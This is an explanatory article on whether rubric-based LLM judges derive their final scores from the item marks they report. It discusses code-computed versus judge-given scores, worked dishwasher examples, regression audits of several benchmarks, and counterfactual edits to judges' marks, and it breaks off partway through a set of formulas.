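# Do Checklist and Rubric Judges Score by the Items They Report?

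## What a rubric judge reports and where its score comes from

A rubric judge is a language model that grades text against a written list of criteria, the rubric. The text is usually written by a model too. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a teacher's tacit sense of quality into explicit criteria that another teacher could apply and get the same result.

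Each criterion on the list is a rubric item. It carries a weight, which is negative when the item describes a fault. The judge marks each item as met or not met, or sometimes gives it a level on a short scale, and may add a sentence of reasons. The output ends with a final score, which is one number or verdict for the whole response.

Developers use these scores in benchmarks to compare models on open-ended work, such as medical advice, that has no simple answer key. They also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

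A list of marks reported with a score sometimes explains the score, depending on how the score was produced. People use the phrase "rubric-based score" for different procedures. In some, a program calculates the score from the marks. In others, the judge writes marks and then picks a score itself. Some judges read the rubric and give a score without writing any marks.

### A rubric with five items

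Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a dishwasher has stopped draining, and a judge grades the reply with this rubric:

| Item | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. States the correct cause | 5 | met | 5 |
| B. Cites a source | 3 | not met | 0 |
| C. Gives a next step | 2 | met | 2 |
| D. Stays under 200 words | 2 | met | 2 |
| E. Contains a false statement | −4 | not met | 0 |

"Not met" is good news for item E, since it means that the judge found no false statement. The usual formula adds the weights of the met items and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

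$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the judge marked the item as met and 0 if not. The denominator is the most a response can earn, in this case 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12. The reply earned 9, so its score is 9/12 = 0.75. Clipping changes any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1. A reply that met only item E would score −4/12 before clipping and 0 after. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, gives the formula in this form and adds a special case for rubrics that list only faults, where the score starts at 1 and falls as the judge finds them.

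Now suppose that the judge, after its five marks, also writes "8 out of 10". The record then holds two candidate scores, 0.75 from the weighted marks and 0.80 from the written number. If the judge may write only whole numbers, it could have added up the weights correctly and rounded 7.5 to 8. It could also have added up nothing and written 8 as its overall impression of a decent answer, and the record would look the same.

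### When a program computes the score

If a program calculates the final score from the judge's marks by a fixed formula, the result is a code-computed score, and any overall rating from the judge, such as "8 out of 10", has no effect on the grade. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI researchers built with 262 physicians, is scored this way. It pairs 5,000 conversations with items that the physicians wrote. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the full scoring rule. Each item has a nonzero weight from −10 to 10. The judge receives the conversation, the response and a single item, and returns a short explanation with a true-or-false mark. Code then calculates the score from the marks and weights.

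The *HealthBench* page in Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of model evaluations, gives an example. A woman with type 2 diabetes is afraid of needles and asks what she should know before she starts insulin. The rubric awards points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin (5), covering safety monitoring (7), addressing her fear of needles (6) and sending her to a clinician about doses (4). It deducts 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overcomplicated explanation. The judge marks the four good items as met and the two faults as not met, so the response scores 22/22. If the judge had found invented information, the same response would have scored 14/22, or 0.64.

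For a fault item, "met" always means that the fault is present, which can be awkward when the item is worded negatively. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench item with weight −5 for a question about neck pain. The item begins "Does not advise on seeking professional help", so a judge must answer "true" to record that the advice is missing.

HealthBench differs from the formula above in one way. It allows a single conversation to have a negative score and clips only the mean over all conversations. If one reply to the dishwasher question scores 0.75, as above, and another meets only item E, clipping each score first gives a mean of 0.375, while HealthBench's method gives about 0.21 from the same marks. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, also adjusts for the length of the response, and *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this adjustment before it averages the grades, so length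 can change the reported score even when no item mentions it.

KWBench, a benchmark of 223 professional tasks such as reading an acquisition offer or drafting a performance plan, uses a harsher rule. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, gives every task fifteen yes-or-no items: five mandatory, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marks each item in its own call and never sees the other fourteen. (This is separate marking; when the judge marks the whole list in one call, the marking is batched.) If the judge fails the response on any mandatory item, the program sets the score to zero. Otherwise the score is

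$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar{g} + 0.25\,\bar{\imath}$$

where $\bar{g}$ and $\bar{\imath}$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal items that the response passed. A response that passes all the mandatory items, four good-to-have items and two ideal ones gets 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. Change one mandatory mark and it gets nothing. Maloo's defence is that professional competence does not average out: a contract review that misses the liability clause leaves the client exposed, however good the rest is. With a gate like this on item B, the dishwasher reply would score 0 instead of 0.75.

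*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, has the judge mark all of a question's items in one call. A program then reports the unweighted share of "yes" marks across the whole benchmark. A question with twenty items therefore counts twice as much as one with ten, whereas HealthBench weights every conversation equally.

In training, the program sometimes computes the score from numbers that the printed marks don't show. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a method that replaces each verdict with the judge's probability that the response satisfies the item. If the dishwasher judge put 0.9 on items A, C and D, 0.2 on B and 0.1 on E, its printed marks would be the ones in the table, but the program would use the probabilities to compute a weighted sum of 8.3 and a reward of 0.69.

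### When the judge sets the score itself

A judge-given score is one that the model writes. It may come with marks or without them.

*RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares model-written rubrics with human ones, includes a prompt it labels OpenRubric, which asks for marks first. The judge evaluates two responses against a checklist, writes a justification that "must be based on the checklist", and then names the winner. No program counts the marks, so only the instruction ties the verdict to the checklist, and a model can fail to follow it.

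*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studies a grading task with the same structure. A model reads a student's answer to a chemistry question, fills in a rubric of six to eight weighted true-or-false entries, and then writes the grade. Somov and colleagues observe that practitioners like such intermediate lists because they expect to inspect and correct them. A teacher who overrules one entry, for example, expects the grade to change accordingly. A code-computed score will, but whether a judge-given score does depends on the model's behaviour and has to be tested. In the dishwasher case, a judge-given score makes "8 out of 10" the official grade and the five marks supporting material.

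Other judges read the whole rubric and return one score without marking each item. This is usually called implicit aggregation. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast it with explicit aggregation, in which code sums the marks. Their implicit judge sees the items with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" and gives a rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. This avoids tuning numerical weights by hand, and the models they trained this way did best overall. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical language model, considered both methods for their training reward and also chose implicit aggregation (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026).

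*Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a prompt that gives such a judge the items as a flat list without weights, requires a whole number from 1 to 5, and forbids a rationale or any other field. Under that prompt, the judge would not be told that the correct cause in the dishwasher rubric is worth 5 points and the word limit only 2. If the judge overlooked a cited source, its output would not show it. The rubric may well have improved the rating, but the judge reports no marks for the items, so the score cannot be faithful or unfaithful to them.

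### Where the record can fail

The fullest kind of record gives a mark and a written reason for every item, followed by an overall score. It depends on three links, and each can fail even when the other two hold.

One kind of error occurs when the judge marks an item incorrectly because it misreads the response or lacks the knowledge to recognize a false statement. Marking an unmet item as met is a false accept, and marking a met item as unmet is a false reject. A false reject usually lowers the score, but on a fault item it raises it. For example, a judge that misses a false statement makes a false reject on item E, and the score comes out too high. Mark accuracy is the rate at which marks agree with what the response contains. Measuring it requires an outside standard, such as the physicians' labels that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses for HealthBench items.

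Another check compares the judge's reason with its mark. A judge might write "the reply mentions experts but names no source" and then mark item B as met. A reader can catch this failure of reason-mark consistency without opening the response, because the reason and the mark contradict each other. Consistency doesn't guarantee a correct mark, since a judge can misread the reply and then give a fluent reason for the wrong mark. A reason may also fit the mark without having produced it. Rao and Callison-Burch require a written reason for every verdict in their framework, but still class such explanations as post-hoc rationalizations that cannot replace human review.

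Score faithfulness means that the final score depends on the reported marks in the way the stated rule requires. If the rule is the weighted formula and the judge changes item C to "not met", the score should fall by 2/12. A judge-given score may fall by more or less than that, or stay the same.

### Faithful is not the same as convincing, or as right

The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining what models do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They give the example of a judge in court who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model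 reached its prediction may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that checking whether explanations help people can't establish whether they show how a system reached its answers. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system worked. A rubric record could likewise be useful without showing where the score came from, if neat and coherent marks happened to accompany the better scores.

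For similar reasons, they exclude human ratings and expert answer keys from tests of faithfulness. An answer key measures whether the model did what it should have done. So a physician's agreement with a judge's marks and final score is evidence that each is correct, but it doesn't show how the judge got from the marks to the score.

Score faithfulness is narrower than the property Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, which concerns a model's whole reasoning process and can't be observed directly. Score faithfulness concerns only the step from a judge's item marks to its overall score, and the rubric's weights determine what that score should be. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree still applies, because a judge might follow its marks on short rubrics and depart from them on long ones. An auditor would want to know how often this happens and by how much the score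 is off.

The dishwasher rubric shows that a score can be perfectly faithful to the judge's marks and still be far too high. Suppose the reply does contain a false statement, but the judge misses it and marks item E "not met". The program then returns 9/12, or 0.75. The correct total is 9 − 4 = 5, so the correct score is 5/12, or 0.42.

Suppose instead that the reply has no false statement and does cite a source, but in a passing phrase that the judge misses when it marks item B. The reply deserves 12/12. The judge's marks still imply 0.75, but it bases its score on the answer as a whole and writes "10 out of 10". That score is correct, and an expert would agree with it, but it is unfaithful because it does not follow from the marks above it.

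That mismatch is visible, but a judge could also form an overall impression worth 7.5, write "7.5 out of 10" and produce marks that happen to add up to 0.75. Its output would look the same as that of a judge that added up the marks to get its score. Somov and colleagues make the general point that a model's answer can agree with its own intermediate list without depending on it.

A correct score computed by code doesn't guarantee correct marks either. Items C and D both have a weight of 2. If a reply states the cause and gives a next step but runs to 300 words and cites nothing, its correct score is 7/12. If a judge wrongly marks C as not met and D as met, the two mistakes cancel out and the program still returns 7/12.

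### What the code can and cannot guarantee

Computing the score in code ensures that it follows from the marks, provided that the program has no bugs and the formula is public. It doesn't show that the marks are correct, because the program receives only the five marks and not the dishwasher reply. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade open-text legal answers, proposes a system that divides the work this way. An examiner writes or reviews the rubric, a model judges the answer, and code computes the total and checks the quotations that the model offers as evidence. The model still decides whether a legal argument satisfies an item.

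Even when a score is calculated exactly from the marks, small errors in the marks can compound. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) considers a rule under which a response passes only if it passes every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct responses, and the errors are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct responses pass, although no single check looks bad on inspection. For a gate of five mandatory items, like the one in KWBench, the figure is $0.95^5$, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of correct responses would score zero, even though each zero would follow exactly from the recorded marks. The 5% error rate is hypothetical, and KWBench's mistakes may well lean towards leniency, because Maloo tells the judge to pass an item whenever the response addresses its substance.

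## Comparing the final score with the reported marks

The easiest way to audit a judge-given score is to compare it with the marks beside it, which doesn't require rereading the response or running the judge again. If the rule for turning marks into a score is stated, an auditor can recompute the score and check each record on its own. Otherwise, the auditor must guess the rule from many records, and a mismatch may come from an error by the judge or from a wrong guess.

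### Recomputing the score from a stated rule

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research practical questions and write reports, scores each task by dividing the total weight of the items the judge passes by the sum of all the weights. The benchmark score is the plain average over all tasks. Anyone who has the marks, the weights and the exact formula can repeat the calculation. The dishwasher formula divides by the positive weights only. The weights in that rubric add up to 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 8, so under the *LifeSearch* rule a reply with 9 points would score 9/8. An auditor who used the wrong denominator would find a mismatch in nearly every record.

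Suppose a developer gives the judge the dishwasher rubric and the usual formula, and tells it to write the total itself. The judge marks A, C and D as met and B and E as not met, so the total should be 9/12. It could go wrong in several ways:

| Total the judge writes | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| 8/12 | Misaddition: the judge adds 5 + 2 + 2 and gets 8 |
| 5/12 | Wrong sign: the judge deducts 4 points for item E, although it marked the fault as absent |
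| 6/12 | Unstated cap: the judge gives at most half the points to any reply without a source |
| 3/12 | Deliberate override: the judge thinks the marks flatter a poor reply and lowers the score |

One record is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right. For example, a judge that forgot to count items C and D would also write 5/12. The explanations are easier to separate with a few hundred records. If the judge applies a cap, no reply without a source will get more than 6 points, while replies that earned less than 6 will keep their correct totals. A sign error occurs only on the fault item. If the judge finds a false statement but adds 4 points instead of subtracting them, the total is 8 points too high. An override is easy to recognize if the judge explains it, but otherwise looks like any other error.

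Coarse scales hide small mistakes. If the judge must give a whole number out of 10, 9/12 becomes 7.5 and 8/12 becomes 6.7, and a judge that rounds 7.5 down will write "7" for both. An auditor could reject some other totals without seeing the marks. For example, a score of 11/12 must be wrong because no combination of the five weights adds up to 11.

A score that doesn't match the judge's marks can still be right, because it may reflect something the rubric's author forgot to include.

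### How often judges get the sum wrong

Some early judges could not reliably add up their own marks. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) asked models to write a short text on a given topic that displayed several named skills, such as metaphor. The graders, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, could award up to one point for each skill and up to one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to a length limit. For example, a text about sewing gets 0 for the logical form modus ponens, 1 for a red herring, 1 for a metaphor, 0.5 for topic, and 1 each for sense and length, for a total of 4.5 out of 6. Both models graded single items acceptably but were "unreliable at simple arithmetic", so Yu and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for separate item grades and added them with a Python script. With separate grades, they could also mark each text three times and take a majority vote on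 every item before adding.

In *CoTAL*, Cohn, Ashwin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to grade sixth-graders' answers about rainfall and runoff. One task had nine items worth a point each, and GPT-4 had to mark each item and give a total. When the prompt asked only for numbers, GPT-4 added its own marks incorrectly in 7 of 32 cases (22%), each time giving a total exactly one point too low, such as 7 when it had awarded 8. With so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%. An improved prompt with worked examples and written reasoning reduced the number of these errors to 2.

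Oddly, these errors all went in the same direction. Cohn and colleagues suspect that nine items were too many, because nine yes-or-no marks can combine in 512 ways and the pattern didn't appear in their five-item task. They have not tested this. The plain prompt also left GPT-4 no room to work through the sum, which probably matters more with nine marks than with five.

Under the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 13 of its 288 marks wrong, so at most 13 answers contained a wrong mark. But 17 of the 32 totals differed from the human grader's. In at least four cases, then, GPT-4 gave the right marks but added them incorrectly, and a one-line script to add the marks would have corrected those totals.

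No one seems to have published a count of addition errors by 2026 judges. Such errors are probably rare now, because current models are much better at arithmetic and many developers leave the addition to code. Researchers now report a different kind of mismatch, in which the judge finds a serious fault and then gives a score that doesn't reflect it.

The clearest case comes from *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which proposes a machine-readable format for research. A model called the Rigor Auditor reports findings about a paper in this format, each with a severity label, and scores the paper from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Each dimension has written descriptions of its levels. To test the auditor, the researchers planted defects in 23 papers, including, in each paper, a claim in favour of an approach that the paper's own log listed as a dead end. The auditor caught all 23 of these claims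 and labelled 22 of them critical. The scale assigns a 1 on the relevant dimension to a paper whose log contradicts its claims, but the auditor gave all 22 of those papers a 3 or a 4 on that dimension.

The auditor's scores depart from the stated rule, because the scale makes no exception for a single planted contradiction in an otherwise sound paper, though such a paper may not deserve the lowest level. *The Last Human-Written Paper* recommends that the next version derive its dimension scores from the list of findings instead of letting the model report them independently.

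*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares model judges with experts who grade students' mathematical solutions. In two of its case studies, the judge names the student's key error but still gives too many points. The paper attributes this less to how the judge detects errors than to how it decides the number of points to deduct. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that recomputing the total can miss the problem, because a judge can give too many points for each step and still add them up correctly.

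### Estimating a rule that nobody stated

Many prompts list criteria without weights and leave the judge to combine them. An auditor then can't recompute the verdict from the marks, but can still check whether verdicts follow the marks in some regular way. This is usually done with regression. The auditor finds the weights that best predict the verdicts across many records, then measures how much variation in the verdicts remains unexplained.

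Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the result "schematic adherence". Their linear model is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict in record $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the judge's score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the estimated weight of that criterion, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the formula misses. Their polynomial model adds squares and products:

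$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \sum_{j \le \ell} \gamma_{j\ell}\, f_{ij} f_{i\ell} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\gamma_{j\ell}$ is the estimated weight of a product of two criterion scores, and the terms with $j = \ell$ are the squares. The products allow the effect of one criterion to depend on another. For example, a judge might give the dishwasher reply zero unless it cites a source. The polynomial can represent this rule by multiplying the other points by the mark for item B. It can only approximate a gate with five mandatory items, like the one in KWBench, because that rule multiplies five marks together and the polynomial multiplies at most two. With five criteria, the linear model has 6 coefficients and the polynomial has 21.

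The measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. $R^2$ is 1 if the formula predicts every verdict exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each time. The unexplained variance is $1 - R^2$. Feuer and colleagues use whichever of the two models fits better, which in their data is always the polynomial. If a judge followed the dishwasher formula exactly, the linear model would recover the weights 5/12, 3/12 and so on, and would leave nothing unexplained except the effect of clipping.

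### What the regression found

Feuer and colleagues applied this method to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The judge sees two responses to a query, one from a fixed baseline model. It compares them on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and briefly justifies each comparison. It then considers how much each criterion should matter for the task and gives an overall verdict. Each comparison has five possible outcomes, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which become scores from 1 to 5. The judge produces all six scores in one pass. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo and two open-weight reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

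| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | Polynomial $R^2$ | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

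Taking the square root of the unexplained variance converts it into points. If a judge's verdicts have a standard deviation of one point, predictions from the five criterion scores would miss by about half a point for GPT-4o-mini (√0.262 ≈ 0.51) and by 0.95 points for DeepSeek without reasoning at its worst. The DeepSeek predictions would be hardly better than guessing its average verdict. The polynomial model explains only two to four percentage points more of the variance than the linear model, so simple interactions between criteria account for little of what remains unexplained. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges fail to implement their rubrics.

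An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), found a much tighter link between criteria and verdicts. It used the same benchmark and the same five criteria but compared the overall scores of whole models. Across four judges, a model's style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with its overall score. The figure was 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The paper interprets this as evidence that judges silently reweight the criteria they receive and favour style. However, the prompt set no priorities among the criteria, so a judge that favoured style broke no stated rule. The correlations also don't show how much weight judges gave each criterion, because style and overall scores may both follow a general impression of the response.

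*Style Outweighs Substance* also includes a more direct test. The researchers introduced the same kind of fault into all of one model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 96% when the responses were sarcastic and by 63% when they were compressed as much as possible. It fell by only 13% when each response had one important fact wrong, and by 8% when the wording was bland and repetitive. This is better evidence about the judge's priorities, because the responses changed while the judge and its instructions stayed the same. However, the faults differ in size, because sarcasm affects a whole response and the factual error is a single claim.

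### Why model averages fit and single verdicts don't

GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both papers. In the 2024 paper, style alone tracked its overall scores almost perfectly, but in the 2025 paper, all five criteria together left a quarter of the variance in its verdicts unexplained. The 2025 criteria could be poor predictors of a single verdict even though they were closely related to each other. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs, so a model that ranked high on one criterion almost always ranked high on the others.

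Averaging can produce both results. Suppose that each of the judge's six scores is the sum of two parts: the general quality of the model that wrote the response, which has a variance of 0.25 across models, and random noise with a variance of 1, which is independent for every score and question. On a single question, the best weighted sum of the five criteria explains

$$R^2 = \frac{0.25^2}{(0.25 + 0.2)(0.25 + 1)} \approx 0.11$$

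of the variance in the verdict. (The 0.2 is the noise that remains after averaging five criteria.) Now average each score over 500 questions. The variance of the noise falls to 1/500, or 0.002, and the correlation between any two average scores rises to 0.25/0.252, or 0.99. This imaginary judge has criteria that correlate above 0.93 across models and explain 11% of its single verdicts, which is about what DeepSeek's criteria explained without reasoning.

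Noise is only one possible cause. If the judge used different but sensible weights for different questions, those differences would also average out. High correlations across models could therefore come from a judge that scores each question noisily or from one that adapts its weights to the question.

Arena-Hard Auto turns verdicts into wins and losses, counts strong preferences three times, and fits an Elo-style rating for each model. Feuer and colleagues found that a linear model on the criteria explains 99.8% of the variance in the resulting rankings and that the polynomial explains all of it. They argue that the conversion hides the judge's uncertainty. The perfect fit may mean less than it appears to, because each of their model sets contains only about a dozen models. If the regression had one row per model, a polynomial with 21 coefficients would fit any numbers perfectly.

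Many noisy verdicts can also produce a legitimate, stable ranking, just as a poll can be accurate without being informative about any one voter. That may be enough for a developer who wants to rank models, but it doesn't explain why a particular reply lost.

### Does unexplained variance mean unfaithful scores?

The prompt in the 2025 experiment gives a good reason for doubt. It tells the judge to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that follows this instruction will give correctness more weight on a physics question than on a request for a poem. The regression uses one set of weights for all questions, so these intended changes in weighting appear as unexplained variance.

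A single formula can leave much of the variance in a judge's verdicts unexplained, even when each verdict follows exactly from the marks and the weights chosen for that question. Suppose a judge bases its verdict only on correctness for half the questions and only on style for the other half, and the two scores are uncorrelated and vary equally. The best single formula weights each criterion by one half and leaves 50% of the variance unexplained. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, only 10% is unexplained, because it matters less which of them the judge uses.

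Reweighting alone is unlikely to explain the worst results. A judge that switched at random among five uncorrelated and equally variable criteria, using one at a time, would leave 80% of the variance in its final scores unexplained, while DeepSeek without reasoning left 87% to 90%. Reweighting could account for most of GPT-4o-mini's 26%. Feuer and colleagues define a version of their model with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, which would help determine how much reweighting contributes, but they calculate their adherence score from a single set of weights.

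Missing data may also have distorted the fit. When the program could not find a score in the judge's output, it recorded a tie. It did this for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's criterion scores, depending on the setting, and for 33% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety scores. If the program lost the criterion scores but kept the verdict, the false ties would have weakened the fit. If it lost the whole output, all six scores would have been recorded as the same middle value, which could have strengthened the fit. Neither possibility explains the overall pattern. In the settings without reasoning, where DeepSeek's fit was worst, the program still found about 79% to 87% of DeepSeek's scores, and it missed only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

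If a judge can give only whole-number scores, some of the variance in those scores will be unexplained even if the judge follows a fixed formula. Rounding to the nearest point adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, which is 8% of the total variance if the scores have a standard deviation of one point.

$R^2$ also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If predictions typically miss by half a point and the verdicts have a standard deviation of one point, 25% of the variance is unexplained. If the responses are closer in quality and the standard deviation is only 0.6 points, the same half-point error leaves 69% unexplained, although the judge is no less faithful. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates a related problem with reliability statistics from educational testing. In simulations with the judge's error rate held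 at 4.72%, changing the set of test items moved one of these statistics from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the items beside any such reliability ratio. An audit of rubric scores could similarly report the typical error in points beside $R^2$.

A good fit would be hard to interpret too, because a judge that writes its marks to match an overall impression will also get a high $R^2$. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that sub-scores from a single call reflect a common impression. Feuer and colleagues collected all six scores in one pass, which favoured a high $R^2$ and makes the low values more striking. For the same reason, GPT-4o-mini's 74% doesn't prove that its verdicts came from its marks. Testing that would require changing a mark and seeing whether the verdict changes.

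### Evidence from newer judges

All four judges in the 2025 experiment are now old, and there is no close replication on current ones. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, use schematic adherence again, but with the same benchmark and the same four judges. They treat the unexplained part of the verdict as bias and add random noise to the scores in proportion to what they can tolerate. The problem with reweighting remains, since a judge that adapted its weights to the question as instructed would count as biased. Unlike the 2025 paper, they attribute most of this bias to weaknesses in the benchmark's design rather than to failures of a particular judge.

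Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *JudgeProfile*. They tested 21 judges, including recent models such as Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4, on 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge picked the better response in each pair and, in separate calls, decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy or humour. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders. They then fitted logistic regressions to the answers that stayed the same, turning a weighted sum of the attributes into a probability that the judge prefers response A.

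With ties and two severely position-biased judges excluded, the attributes correctly predicted the judge's own choice 82% of the time on average, ranging from 72% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model to 87% for Gemma-4-31B. A judge listed as R1-32B, apparently the same model that did so badly in 2025, reached 82%.

These results aren't comparable with those of 2025, though they look much better, because they measure accuracy rather than explained variance. Guessing between two responses is right half the time. If the choices and the predictions are both evenly split between A and B, an accuracy of 82% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 and an $R^2$ of about 0.41. That leaves 59% unexplained, close to the average of 55% that Feuer and colleagues report. This rough conversion suggests that the gain in predictability with newer judges may be smaller than the accuracy figure implies. R1-32B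 does improve on its earlier results, perhaps because 87 attributes capture more than five criteria do.

The experiment asks about each attribute in a separate call, so the judge doesn't have its own marks in its prompt when it picks the better response. High accuracy means that the judge's choices agree with the marks it gave separately, but it doesn't show whether the judge would use a list of marks it had just written.

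Some of Cao and colleagues' findings support the idea that judges have stable priorities of their own. When they estimated a judge's weights from two halves of the data, the estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of at least 0.91. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. For one pair of answers about home workouts, all 19 judges in this part of the analysis agreed that response B was more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found response A more insightful. The 19 judges still split 8 to 11 on which response was better.

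When two judges agreed on every attribute on which both had a consistent opinion, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. So without a stated rule, the same marks can accompany opposite verdicts, and an auditor who has only the marks can't tell which verdict is unfaithful.

Still, the differences in weights had little effect on how well the attributes predicted each judge's choices. When the researchers replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the attributes predicted its choices 80% of the time, down from 82%. A single formula may therefore also lose little accuracy if a judge's weights vary moderately from question to question. This evidence is indirect, since the experiment exchanged weights between judges and not between questions.

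Giving judges a rubric made their choices harder to predict from the attribute judgments they made without one. For four judges, Cao and colleagues selected the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels and put them in the prompt as criteria. Agreement with the reference labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, but the original attribute judgments predicted all four judges' choices less well, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. The researchers conclude that a rubric doesn't give direct control over how a judge weights the attributes. Because the original judgments were made without the rubric, it's also possible that the rubric changed how the judges understood the attributes.

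## Changing a mark to see whether the score follows

A judge's overall impression can produce both its marks and its score, so the two can match in every record even if the score doesn't depend on the marks. Recomputing the total or fitting a regression can't rule this out.

An auditor can test whether the score depends on the marks by changing one mark in the judge's list and having the judge write the final score again. The dishwasher reply, the rubric and the instructions stay the same. If item A, the correct cause, changes from met to not met, the reply keeps only the 4 points for C and D, so the score should fall from 9/12 (0.75) to 4/12 (0.33). A judge that scores by its impression of the reply will again write something close to 0.75, because the reply hasn't changed.

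A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the auditor can put the edited list in the judge's own unfinished message, end the message at "Final score:" and let the model fill in the number. Causal inference researchers call this an intervention and write it as $do(M = m^*)$, where $M$ is the list of marks and $m^*$ is the edited version. The notation distinguishes setting the marks to $m^*$ from finding records in which the judge chose $m^*$ itself. In those records, the reply would usually be different too.

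Editing a mark tests only whether the score depends on the marks. A judge could pass this test even if it chose its original marks to fit an overall impression.

### Four tasks with a fixed rule

Somov and colleagues chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate list into a final answer, so each edit to the list has one correct answer. They tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters: six Qwen 3 models, three from the Llama 3 family, two Falcon 3 models and one Gemma 2 model.

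| Task | What the model writes first | Final answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 6 to 8 true-or-false marks on a student's chemistry answer | A grade | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions about a claim | Supported or refuted | 178 |
| TabFact | A formal query that checks a statement against a table | True or false | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | The value of each variable as a short Python function runs | The function's output | 788 |

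RiceChem, the chemistry grading task described earlier, is the closest of the four to rubric judging. The paper describes its items as weighted, but the prompt defines the grade as the number of items marked true, so every item is worth one point and none deducts points.

Each model first wrote its list and its answer. If the list was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, which they call a correction. If the list was right, they added an error that changed the answer it implied, which they call a counterfactual edit. The model then gave a new final answer to the same input.

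Let $\hat m_i$ be the model's own list for example $i$ and $\hat y_i$ its first answer. Let $m_i^*$ be the edited list, $\hat y_i^*$ the answer that follows it, and $C$ the rule that turns a list into an answer. There are three measures:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat m_i) = \hat y_i\right]$$

$$F_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i^*) = \hat y_i^*\right]$$

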